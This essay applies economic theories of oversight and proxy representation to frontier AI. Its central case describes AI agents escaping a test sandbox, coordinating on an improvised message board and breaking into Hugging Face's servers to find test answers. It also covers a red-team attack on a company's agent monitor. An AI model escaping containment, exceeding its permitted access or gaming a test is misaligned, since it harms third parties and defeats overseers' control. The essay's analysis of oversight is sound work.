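# Who can oversee advanced AI on behalf of future generations

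## The question and why advanced AI raises it

"Who will guard the guards?" is the usual English translation of *quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, a line from Juvenal's *Satire 6*. People now quote it to make the general point that anyone with the power to watch others may need watching too. The poem, written in the late first or early second century, is a long and hostile one about Roman wives. A man's old friends advise him to lock his wife indoors under guard. The poet replies that the guards are the weak point, since the wife "arranges accordingly and begins with them". A longer version of the passage, which survives in one Oxford manuscript, adds that the guards share in the young lady's escapades and "participation seals their lips". Scholars still dispute how much of the longer version Juvenal wrote.

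Nearly five centuries earlier, a speaker in Plato's *Republic* had dismissed the same idea. Socrates and his companions are designing a city protected by a class of guardians, and are discussing how the guardians should care for their bodies. Socrates remarks that a guardian is the last person who should get drunk and not know where he is. Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd "that a guardian should need a guard". The exchange is about drink, and Plato does not turn it into an argument about political power at this point. But it assumes that the city chooses and trains its guardians so carefully that one who needs a minder has already failed at the job. Juvenal does not share this assumption, because his guards are ordinary men and the wife knows what they want.

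Economists have a vocabulary for such arrangements. A principal is the party whose interests someone else should serve, and an agent is the party whom the principal appoints to serve them. In the poem the husband is the principal and the guards are his agents. Capture is the state of an overseer that has come to serve the interests of those it oversees, which is what happens to the guards. (The AI industry uses "agent" for something else: an AI agent is a program that carries out long tasks on its own.)

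### Frontier developers and the parts of oversight

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) also counts xAI and Microsoft. Meta builds such systems too.

These companies know far more about their systems than any government does. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect the gap to widen, because developers will probably be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. The models companies use internally will usually be more capable than the ones they sell, and may run with fewer safeguards. An overseer who waits for a product's release may therefore start late and examine a weaker system than the one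 the company uses internally.

The companies' decisions may also affect people who are not yet born, especially if some of those decisions cannot be undone. In the economists' terms, future people are principals who can neither appoint nor dismiss an agent. They cannot vote, sue or complain to a newspaper. An overseer who fails the living public, which can do all of these things, is unlikely to serve future people better.

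Oversight, in the sense that matters here, is the ability to do four things:

- see what a developer does
- judge it
- make the developer stop or change
- answer to someone for having done so

An overseer is any person or body that carries out some part of oversight, and most carry out only part of it. A journalist with a leaked memo can see a problem and judge it but cannot make anyone stop. A court can order a company to stop, but it depends on others to bring it the evidence. An engineer on call may be able to see a problem, judge it and halt the work within minutes, yet answer to nobody outside the firm. Juvenal's question of who guards the guards is about this last part of oversight, whom the overseer answers to.

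What the overseer examines also matters. The narrowest option is to examine a single model. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, evaluated how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out cyberattacks. Most outside testing takes roughly this form, according to Charnock and colleagues, with evaluators reaching the model through an external interface, usually before release, and not seeing the systems around it.

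Overseeing an AI company means examining the systems around its models. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, had a staff member spend three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The exercise exposed several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. Testing the model alone would not have revealed them, because they were in the monitoring system.

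The direction of the whole field is a still larger thing to oversee. In early September 2026 three state legislators, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, called on the leading companies to negotiate a common framework for the pace of development, with third parties to verify it. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as conceding that this would not replace government action, which they expected to be slower than the technology. They had no power to enforce their request, but it addressed a problem that inspecting one company cannot solve, because how fast each developer moves depends partly on its rivals. Every model could pass its tests and every company could follow its own rules while the field moved faster than anyone thought wise. Later generations will inherit the combined result of what all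 the companies do.

The candidates for this oversight are public regulators, intelligence and security services, academics and scientific panels, the companies and their industry bodies, outside evaluators and auditors, employees, legislatures, and courts. Some people in the industry would rely less on any appointed overseer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, have argued that a safer future is one in which power over AI is widely spread. In remarks that the Los Angeles Times quoted in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), they compared AI safeguards to better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, which made cars safer without stopping people from driving. Their argument has some merit, since a single overseer is a single point of failure. But traffic laws need someone to enforce them, and car crashes happen in public,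 while much of a frontier developer's work does not.

### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

OpenAI tests how well its models can find and exploit security flaws by running them with some safeguards off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. In July 2026, AI agents in one such test escaped that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for the answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI had never meant to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model, was also involved.

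The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team sees an AI agent using an improvised message board, and cases of AI agents reaching the internet against the rules. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call responders advise that the test need not stop. |
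| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that AI agents have taken control of an internal software service. They take it offline. Cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. |
| 11–13 July | AI agents break into part of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that its monitoring has caught an intrusion by an autonomous AI system and that it has told law enforcement. It does not know which model was behind the attack. |
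| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI points to unusual activity on its own network. Nobody yet connects it with Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare what they have found. OpenAI concludes that its AI agents were probably responsible and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

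The damage was modest. The AI agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, and nobody was hurt. The case is useful mainly because the record is unusually full, so we can examine what each overseer had seen and when.

OpenAI's own staff had seen the most. Some had noticed AI agents behaving in forbidden ways about eight weeks before the company understood what its agents had done to Hugging Face. On 27 June, the on-call responders in effect had to carry out the first three parts of oversight at once, and they judged that the test could continue. What they and others had noticed was not widely shared. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand, in early July, that the message board existed or why it mattered, and that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

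It is not clear that a better alarm would have helped. Vinton Cerf, a vice-president at Google, wondered in his column *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?* whether engineers could build "watcher networks" to signal when another neural network had made a bad decision. OpenAI and Hugging Face both had automated monitoring. Hugging Face credits AI-assisted detection with exposing the attack, and OpenAI's tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The failure came after the alert, when people had to decide what it meant and whom to tell.

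OpenAI also has an internal oversight body, the Safety and Security Committee. In its public statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the committee as overseeing the review of the incident and receiving regular briefings on the new controls. Both tasks came after the incident, and OpenAI gave no indication that the committee had heard about the events of May and June. OpenAI also wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is a fair description of the alert of 19 July, but by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days and Hugging Face had already announced it.

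Overseers outside the company had much less information. The UK AI Security Institute had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long, multi-step cyber operations, and OpenAI cited that finding in the same statement. But the institute could not learn from testing a model's abilities what a company's AI agents were doing on a particular weekend, and most of the activity came from the other model. The European Union's AI Office was not yet a working source of information on such events. In late July, Arnold and Llerena still wrote of the reports it would "soon" receive. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, investigated the AI agents' behaviour only after the event and on terms that OpenAI agreed with them.

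California had a law on the subject, SB 53, and two ways it might have learned something. One was through summaries that large frontier developers must send to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, these summaries cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of a developer's models and are normally due every three months. A summary reflects what the company has assessed, so it would be unlikely to include an alert that the company's own leaders had not understood.

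Through the other channel, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the same office testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three of the four kinds of incident in the law require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and only if the episode demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Before the hearing, Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face case might meet some of these conditions but doubted that it met all of them. They also objected that officials often cannot tell whether an incident was deceptive, or a sign of greater danger, until they have the information that a report would give them.

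Hugging Face had contacted law enforcement by 16 July but could not yet name the model. Hugging Face, the victim, was the first party outside OpenAI to notice the attack, and it stopped the intrusion on its own systems before anyone at OpenAI knew of the connection. It had no oversight role and was only defending its servers. If the AI agents had attacked a target with weaker monitoring, or one less willing to publish, the public might have waited much longer than five days between hearing of the attack and learning whose models had carried it out.

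Other bodies began to act once the facts were out. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that by late August Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, other states had asked it to preserve documents, and the company was holding back some of its own model work. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. He called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety and, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, described it as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had investigated openly.

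Bonta's claims are one side's case in a lawsuit. OpenAI's own chronology partly supports them, confirming that staff saw warning signs in May, June and early July. It is harder to say whether a careful company would have read those signs correctly at the time, and the chronology cannot settle this because OpenAI compiled it with hindsight.

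## Why overseers need overseeing, and what can end the chain

A husband who doesn't trust the guards at his wife's door can hire someone to watch them. But the new man may be no more trustworthy than the guards, so he needs a watcher too, and so does that watcher. This is the regress of overseers, in which each overseer seems to need another, without end. Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on how to design economic rules, made it the subject of his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz 2007). He remarked that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available", so the regress seems to rule out enforcement altogether.

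The argument rests on three premises:

- Overseers have interests of their own.
- Someone can buy or bend those interests.
- Whoever oversees the overseers has the same weakness.

If all of them hold at every level, another level of oversight only moves the problem up a step.

### Testing the premises

Overseers have interests of their own, which need not be financial. Checking is tiring, and outsiders often can't tell a person who checks badly from one who checks well. In *Monitoring with Career Concerns*, Marinovic and Szydlowski (2020) modelled a monitor whose ability to detect manipulation fades unless she keeps investing in it. The longer she goes without detecting any, the less others think of her ability and the bolder the person she monitors becomes. Her falling reputation also gives her less reason to invest. She ends up letting her ability decay, even though nobody bribes her and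 she could have prevented manipulation permanently.

It is less clear that everyone has a price. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports a field experiment that varied how closely an employer monitored its staff. A significant fraction of employees shirked when monitoring slackened, as a purely calculating cheat would, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the change. Employees' responses were related to how they felt their employer treated them in general. The temptations in an ordinary job are small, though, so the experiment does not show how many of the employees who kept working would have turned down a fortune. Employers also cannot identify honest applicants just from knowing that honest people exist.

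Self-interest can also bias overseers without anything resembling a bribe. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to write a mild report this year. In a field experiment in India, auditors reported more truthfully once the companies they audited no longer chose and paid them.

The weakest premise is that each overseer must share the weakness of the one below. Hurwicz described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to their own supervisors. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting operation that led to arrests and prosecutions. Hurwicz did not suppose that these unelected officials were unusually virtuous. The sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame for the corruption. The chain ended because they had more to gain from exposing the bribery than from joining it. The number of levels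 did not end it, since several levels of supervision had already failed.

### Paying overseers enough to fear dismissal

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler assumed that enforcers can be bribed and proposed two ways to make bribing them too expensive. One is to monitor enforcers and pay them so well that they fear losing their jobs. The other is to give them a share of the compensation that victims claim.

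Under the pay method, an overseer who keeps quiet about a violation gains b, but if caught she loses R, the future income from this job above what she could earn elsewhere. If the probability of being caught is q, her expected loss is qR, so silence does not pay when qR exceeds b. For example, if silence is worth $2 million to her and the chance of detection is one in ten, R must exceed $20 million to deter her.

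Few public servants have that much to lose. An official who earns $100,000 a year more than she could elsewhere, and has 20 years left to work, has an R of $2 million if we ignore interest. Even if she were certain to be caught, she would lose only as much as she gains by staying silent. If the premium is $200,000 a year, R is $4 million, and silence stops being profitable only if the chance of detection is above one half. A state that cannot afford high salaries has to catch a larger share of its corrupt officials.

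R also shrinks as the official nears retirement. In her last year at work she has almost no future salary to lose, so the scheme needs a pension that she forfeits for misconduct. These terms would attract many applicants, so the state can recover some of the cost by charging an entrance fee, which acts as a bond. A fee of several million dollars would restrict the work to rich people and people with rich backers, and those backers may themselves need overseeing. The scheme also fails if the offender offers the official a better-paid job, because dismissal then costs her little.

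The regress also remains, because q depends on somebody catching the overseer. The formula does make that person's job easier, since with a large enough R, catching one corrupt inspector in ten is enough. But if an inspector's supervisor is the only person who could catch her, an offender who bribes the supervisor brings q down to zero, and the inspector will then keep quiet for next to nothing. So silencing a whole chain costs about as much as bribing the person at the top, however many people stand below, and adding a level helps only if the new person at the top is harder to bribe.

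The reasoning in Polinsky and Shavell's *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement* suggests that an overseer who sometimes takes bribes can still be better than none. A bribe weakens deterrence because it costs the offender less than the penalty it replaces. The state may be unable to make up the difference by raising the penalty, for example because the fine already takes everything the offender has. The paper found that it may still be worth spending money to detect and punish bribery, though the best available policy may leave some bribery undeterred. Enforcement makes the offender weigh the bribe plus the chance of a penalty for paying it. If the fine for a violation is $10 million and the usual bribe is $4 million, an expected penalty of $3 million for bribery raises the cost of escaping the fine to $7 million.

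Giving enforcers a share of the proceeds can make bribes less attractive. An enforcer who keeps a $10 million fine has no reason to accept a $4 million bribe, but she now has an interest in violations continuing. In *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a later model of enforcers who are paid for each detection, strong deterrence reduces their revenue. The enforcers anticipate this, so the authorities may be unable to get them to monitor intensively. *The Private Enforcement of Law*, a reply to Becker and Stigler, argued that private enforcement is clearly preferable in fewer areas than they believed, and that the existing division between public and private enforcers might be about right. A share of the proceeds also requires a violation that a court can recognise and price, so it suits theft or fraud better than the complaint that a whole industry is moving too fast.

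### When the supervisor and the supervised agree

Jean Tirole's 1985 working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, published as a journal article the following year, examines what happens when an overseer can make a private deal with the person she oversees. In its three-level hierarchy, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, for a principal who sees only that they arrive. A supervisor takes a sample, counts the faults and reports the number, which she can understate.

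If the principal can see every payment that changes hands, he can pay the supervisor a fixed wage, which gives her no reason to lie, and use her reports to reward the worker for good pieces. The information costs him no more than her wage.

Now suppose the worker and the supervisor can pay each other in secret. The worker loses $100 for each fault in the report, and the supervisor finds five. The worker would pay up to $500 for a report of no faults, and a supervisor on a fixed wage would gain by accepting any bribe. If the principal offered her a bonus of $60 per reported fault, each one would still cost the pair $40 together, so they would do better to report none and share the saving. A bonus of $120 would make things worse, because the pair would gain $20 from every reported fault and could profit by making faulty pieces on purpose.

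Tirole concluded that in this case the supervisor is completely useless. The principal cannot get information from her at any price, so he would not hire her. The case is extreme, as Tirole acknowledged, because the principal has no evidence of quality except her report. If the principal can observe some outcome that depends on quality, such as the number of customers who return their goods, he can tie the supervisor's pay to it and give her a reason to be strict.

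Much therefore depends on whether anyone can check an overseer's report against another source. Hugging Face's announcement of the break-in was such a source, because anyone could afterwards compare it with what people at OpenAI had noticed and passed on. If the AI agents had done the same things entirely inside OpenAI's network, outsiders would have had only the company's account.

Hidden payments are rarely money, according to Tirole. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who had studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly, as evidence that supervisors take sides. Crozier found that foremen usually sided with their workers and that it was very hard to get information from them about their workshops. Technical engineers likewise protected the privileges of their maintenance workers. These observations of two organisations do not prove that anyone was returning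 a favour, but they fit Tirole's prediction that information will stop at the middle of a hierarchy.

The theory also explains why organisations might prefer short relationships between supervisors and workers. Long ones give them time to build trust and repay favours, which Tirole saw as a reason for consulting firms and rotating corps of civil servants. However, rotation also reduces expertise. An evaluator who spends three years with one frontier developer will have more friends there than a newcomer, but will also understand its systems better.

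The deal can even come before the supervisor starts monitoring. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to a worker who pays the supervisor not to monitor. They found that the principal can ignore this danger when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. When supervision is expensive, the danger is harder to dismiss. It is also harder to prove, because a supervisor who never looked has no suppressed report for an investigator to find.

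### Testing overseers with planted violations

An overseer who would rather not do the work can fail without being bribed. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) proposed a contract that makes monitors put in the effort to look and then report truthfully, even when only they know what they saw. The working-paper version (Rahman 2010) introduces the contract using a restaurant as an example.

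Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to count the money in the till every night and report any mismatch with the customers' bills. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count the money either. If she paid him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he would report one every night, and if the bonus were for finding none, he would never report one.

Ann solves this by occasionally taking money from the till without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob can be sure of his wage only if he counts the money and reports what he finds.

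Rahman worked out the payments for a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Effort costs each of them 1. The owner usually asks Friday to work but sometimes secretly asks him to shirk. If the owner asks Friday to work 90% of the time, then Robinson, when he is on duty, earns 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for correctly reporting work and 1/0.1, or 10, for correctly reporting shirking. He earns nothing for a wrong report.

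- If Robinson monitors, his average pay is 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. The effort costs him 1, which leaves 1.
- If he rests and always reports work, his average pay is 0.9 × 1.11 = 1.
- If he rests and always reports shirking, his average pay is 0.1 × 10 = 1.

He comes out the same in each case, and a slight increase in the payments makes monitoring the best choice.

The reward for correctly reporting shirking must grow as the planted cases become rarer. If the owner asks Friday to shirk only one time in a hundred, Robinson must earn 100 for spotting it. Rahman accepted that limits on what real employers can pay restrict what the contract can achieve. Planted shirking also wastes Friday's labour, though a harmless signal would work as well, and Rahman suggested having Friday change the colour of his socks.

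The contract deals with any neglect that a test could reveal. Rahman also considered shortcuts that no test could reveal. If a shortcut would look the same as proper monitoring whatever the workers did, it catches their violations just as well, so the owner can let the monitor take it. The monitor may then find a further shortcut, but if she has a finite number of options, the sequence stops at some behaviour where any profitable departure would be detectable. The owner therefore does not need a second monitor.

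Such tests are common. Rahman mentioned two from the US. The Transportation Security Administration adds images of bombs to what airport baggage inspectors see on their screens, and government investigators smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test its patrols. Police departments have dropped wallets containing marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether they would hand them in. METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring system was a broadly similar test. A developer or a regulator could also slip staged rule-breaking into the activity that on-call staff review. Repeated tests would show how often staff let a serious case pass, which can't be learned from a single real alert like OpenAI's of 27 June.

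Collusion is the main weakness, as Rahman said. If Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked him to do, both of them can take the day off and Robinson can still give the right answer. The owner can adjust the payments so that Friday doesn't want to tell Robinson, but he can't stop Robinson from buying the information. With a second worker, the owner can write a contract that resists collusion.

The contract also depends on who runs the test. If Robinson were the owner, he would pay Friday's wages himself, and once the work was done he would have no reason to verify it. A developer that plants violations to test its own staff is in a better position than Robinson, since it may want to know how good its monitoring is. But it also decides how hard the test is and whether to tell anyone the result.

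### Honest people, voters and circles of guards

Hurwicz approached the regress by separating the rules a legislature writes from the choices people actually have. The written rules describe a game with only legal moves, but people play what he called the "true game", which also has illegal moves. Some economists had argued that a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone, needs no enforcement. Hurwicz replied that this considers only the legal moves. A player who cannot gain from another legal move may still gain a great deal by cheating. Enforcement succeeds when the consequences of cheating make it less attractive than following the rules.

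Some of those consequences need no human guard. Hurwicz gave the example of a device in car parks that slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. OpenAI's isolated test environment was a similar physical barrier, but its AI agents got out.

Hurwicz put more weight on people he called "intervenors", whose ethical standards rule out corrupt behaviour and who have enough power, money, charisma or status to make lower-level guardians behave. A chain that reaches an intervenor can stop there. Glaucon assumed that all guardians are intervenors, and Juvenal assumed that none are. Hurwicz thought intervenors were rare but did exist, and pointed to judges who honestly try to apply the constitution as they understand it. He described his evidence as "casual empiricism". The experiment by Nagin and colleagues gives some support to the idea that many people do not cheat whenever they can.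 But an intervenor needs authority as well as honesty, so an honest engineer whom managers can ignore does not end the chain. Hurwicz said that well-functioning societies try to choose judges and rulers from among such people, but the choosers must be able to recognise them and want to appoint them.

For anyone who doubts that intervenors exist, Hurwicz offered an answer based on self-interest. Suppose inspectors fail to protect citizens from dangerous behaviour, and their supervisors are also corrupt but hold elected office. Citizens harmed by the failure have a reason to vote the supervisors out, and the next supervisors, who want to keep their jobs, have a reason to make the inspectors work. The chain ends with voters, who are also the people the inspectors are supposed to protect. It works only if voters find out what has gone wrong and care enough to vote on it. Hurwicz also noted that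 a society's values may not support a rule, and suggested Prohibition in the United States as a possible example.

A chain of overseers needs no final overseer if it loops back to its start. Hurwicz imagined three guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. He said this works if being watched is enough to make someone truthful. That is a demanding condition, because all three guards could agree to split the treasure.

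James Madison addressed this difficulty in 1788 in *Federalist* 51, a newspaper essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. He did not expect officials to be angels, so he wanted to give the members of each branch of government "the necessary constitutional means and personal motives" to resist encroachment by the others. The means are powers such as the president's veto and the legislature's control of taxes and spending, and the motive is ambition. A branch loses power when it lets another encroach, whereas the three guards can all get richer by agreeing to look away.

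Madison's checks between the branches of government weaken when the officials who run them share the same aims, for instance because one party controls every branch. He described these checks as "auxiliary precautions" and called dependence on the people the "primary control" on government.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, found mutual checks working on a much smaller scale. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared communities that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation water for generations with others whose arrangements had broken down. Where the arrangements lasted, the monitors were either users of the resource or answerable to the users. In some irrigation systems, for example, farmers take turns drawing water. The next farmer is already waiting at the channel, so he can easily see whether his neighbour stops on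 time, and he loses water if he doesn't look. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes had held that agreements need an external sovereign to enforce them. Hurwicz noted that Ostrom and her co-authors James Walker and Roy Gardner disagreed, and stressed that members of a group can enforce agreements on one another.

The lasting communities she studied were mostly small, and their members could see what the others took. Frontier developers are few enough to know one another, but they cannot see into each other's data centres, and neither can most of the people who would suffer from a serious failure. Engineers within a company are better placed to notice problems, but it is the company's management, not the public, that can dismiss them.

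### When more overseers mean less oversight

Appointing more overseers to make up for an unreliable one may backfire. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US authorities quickly deployed more security forces at nuclear facilities, and experts urged Congress to add more. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could produce less security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, listed his three reasons as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

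A common-mode error defeats several safeguards together, as when a newly hired guard is working for the attackers and lets them past the rest. Social shirking occurs when each guard relaxes because others are on duty. Overcompensation occurs when people take more risks because they feel better protected. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system as it gained more guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Such a simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how often it operates at real sites.

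Specialists disagreed about how far the argument goes. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed that it is wrong to treat guards like spare parts in a machine, which do not affect each other's performance. He thought the issue arose wherever someone must decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) objected that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to nuclear security, and that planners should base their response to terrorism on risk analysis. Even if he was right about nuclear sites, the arithmetic of shared errors applies to any group of overseers.

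Suppose that each of three overseers misses a given fault 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Now suppose that half of each overseer's misses come from a shared cause, such as a misleading document that they all read. That cause is present 10% of the time, and whenever it is, all three miss the fault. In the other 90% of cases, each overseer independently misses it about 11% of the time, which keeps the individual rate at 20%. The chance that all three miss it is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³, or about 10%.

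| Number of overseers | All miss the fault, if independent | All miss the fault, if half of each one's misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

If the overseers share a cause of failure, the second one cuts the risk nearly in half, but later ones reduce it by almost nothing, and no number of them can bring it below 10%. Removing the shared cause would reduce the risk far more than appointing a fourth or fifth overseer.

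Shirking can wipe out the benefit of extra overseers even when their failures have no shared cause. Suppose one careful overseer misses 20% of faults. Three independent overseers who are equally careful would all miss the same fault only 0.8% of the time (20% × 20% × 20%). If each relaxes so much that they miss more than about 58% of faults, all three together will miss a fault more often than the one careful overseer would alone. Shirking would have to be severe to make three overseers worse than one, but much milder shirking would still raise their joint miss rate well above 0.8%.

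For frontier AI, the most likely shared cause of failure among overseers is the developer. A regulator may read the company's risk summary, an evaluator may test the model it supplies, and a board committee may hear from its executives. If the company has misunderstood its own system, all three may miss the same fault. Hugging Face's evidence came from its own servers, so it did not depend on OpenAI's understanding of events. An overseer with a separate source of information can be more useful than several who rely on the developer's account, even if she is less expert than they are.

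### The need for a principal

All of these remedies rely on somebody who wants honest oversight and can reward or punish the people who provide it. Becker and Stigler need a government that will pay the high salary and carry out the dismissal. Rahman's contract fails if Ann does not care whether the till is right. Tirole's principal may be badly informed, but he always wants to know about the faults. Circles of overseers have no single person at the top, but Madison's still depends on voters, and Ostrom's depends on farmers who notice when the water runs short.

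The models take this principal as given, which is reasonable for a restaurant or a factory but less so for a frontier developer. The developer's shareholders can replace the board, but they may profit from the risk that an overseer should stop. Voters can remove a government that oversees the company badly, if they learn of the failure in time and care about it more than about taxes or hospitals. Hurwicz's answer works for voters because they are alive to experience the harm and vote afterwards, unlike people who are not yet born.

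## Acting for people who are not yet born

A proxy representative speaks for people who cannot appoint or dismiss a representative themselves, such as future generations. These people also cannot give her instructions or warn her that a policy is hurting them. Guardians do something similar for small children, but a proxy for people born in 2150 will never hear from any of them, whereas a child can cry and may grow up and ask how the guardian used the money.

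Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), still a common starting point for philosophers, distinguished several meanings of representation. A representative may be someone whom others have authorised to act for them, or someone who must answer to them afterwards. She may resemble them, as a parliament with many farmers resembles a country with many farmers. Or she may act in their interests while staying responsive to their wishes, which Pitkin put at the centre of political representation. Future people cannot authorise anybody or hold anybody to account, and nobody knows enough about them to pick someone who resembles them. A proxy can at best provide part of what Pitkin meant, because she can try to act in their interests but cannot respond to wishes they have not yet formed.

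### Presentism and democratic trusteeship

Elected governments tend to favour people alive and voting now over later generations, even when politicians mean well. Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, called this tendency presentism and gave four causes. People prefer benefits that arrive soon. An old democratic principle treats the people a law affects as its best judges, which in practice means the people it affects now. Officials hold power for a limited time and want results before they leave. And older voters are numerous, so they win benefits that today's children will pay for without getting the same in return.

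Presentism, the bias toward people alive today, differs from ordinary short-sightedness. A voter who neglects her own old age can learn that saving would benefit her. Nobody can use that argument to persuade her to make sacrifices for people living in 2200, because the benefits would go to them. Thompson also saw some merit in the bias, since a government that attends to living citizens is less likely to sacrifice a whole generation for a distant utopia.

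In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill sort the causes of political short-termism into a lack of knowledge, a lack of motivation, and institutions that hold back even well-informed and well-meaning officials. The right remedy depends on the cause. Better forecasts help an official who doesn't know about a danger, but they do little for a minister who knows about it and faces an election in eighteen months.

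Thompson's own remedy, which he calls democratic trusteeship, gives a proxy a narrower task than looking after future people's welfare as a whole. The living act as trustees of the democratic process. They should make sure that later citizens can still decide for themselves, with working institutions and enough information to reach a settled judgment, but they need not work out what those citizens will want. In the less demanding version, each generation leaves its successors at least as much control over their collective decisions as it has. In the more demanding version, it leaves them as much control as it can without reducing its own.

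A trustee concerned only with democratic capacity would ask whether people in 2150 will still be able to switch an AI system off, break up a company or repeal a law. She would not have to guess whether they will want machine doctors or machine friends. But if an engineered epidemic killed a tenth of the population and left parliament working, she would struggle to explain why it was her business, even though it would be a terrible thing to leave to later generations.

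### Objections to proxies

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised the most puzzling objection, the non-identity problem. Suppose a government must choose between building AI quickly and building it slowly. The choice affects who takes which job, who meets whom and when couples conceive. A child conceived a month later is a different child, because it comes from a different egg and sperm. After a century or two, hardly anyone alive would have existed under the other policy. Suppose a woman has a hard life in 2200 because the government chose to build AI quickly. If her life is still worth living, she cannot say that the choice made her worse off, because she would never have been born under the slower policy. So when a proxy claims that a policy harms the future people they represent, the claim seems to be true of none of them.

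Parfit held that such policies can still make the outcome worse. If the same number of people will live either way, he argued, it is worse if those who do live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This principle compares outcomes, so it applies even when no individual is worse off in one than in the other. It does not cover policies that lead to different numbers of people. Utilitarians can compare those policies by adding up everyone's welfare, but Thompson pointed out that doing so may favor an ever larger population with ever poorer lives. He also thought citizens care less about an abstract total than about people they might harm.

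Democratic trusteeship avoids much of the difficulty because the trustee maintains a process for whoever exists in the future, just as a town can maintain a bridge without knowing who will cross it. The problem is also milder over short periods. Many people alive today will still be alive in 2080, and a bad decision now can leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

A more practical objection is that a proxy will only voice her own opinions. An environmentalist may claim that future people want forests, and an AI executive may claim that they want inexpensive AI. Future people cannot contradict either of them. In Tirole's model, a supervisor is useless when the principal has no evidence beyond her report. Future people are in a weaker position than that principal, since they cannot read the report until the supervisor is gone.

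There are some partial answers. We can be fairly sure that nobody in the future will want foul air or chronic disease, so a proxy who opposes them is not inventing a preference. A narrow mandate also leaves her less room for her own politics. *Who should represent future generations in climate planning* (2022) proposes criteria for selecting representatives whom future generations could hypothetically accept. But living people have to judge what future people would accept, and they are likely to conclude that future people would share their views. Thompson relied partly on the role itself, since people assigned a role often change how they think and argue. Experiments could at least test that claim.

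The remaining objection is that future people deserve consideration but do not need a representative. A legislature can pass laws for their benefit without appointing anyone to speak for them, just as it can for animals. Most people also care about their children and grandchildren. An official who gives weight to people who do not yet exist, and whom voters cannot remove, may reduce some of the trust that the government needs for any long-term policy.

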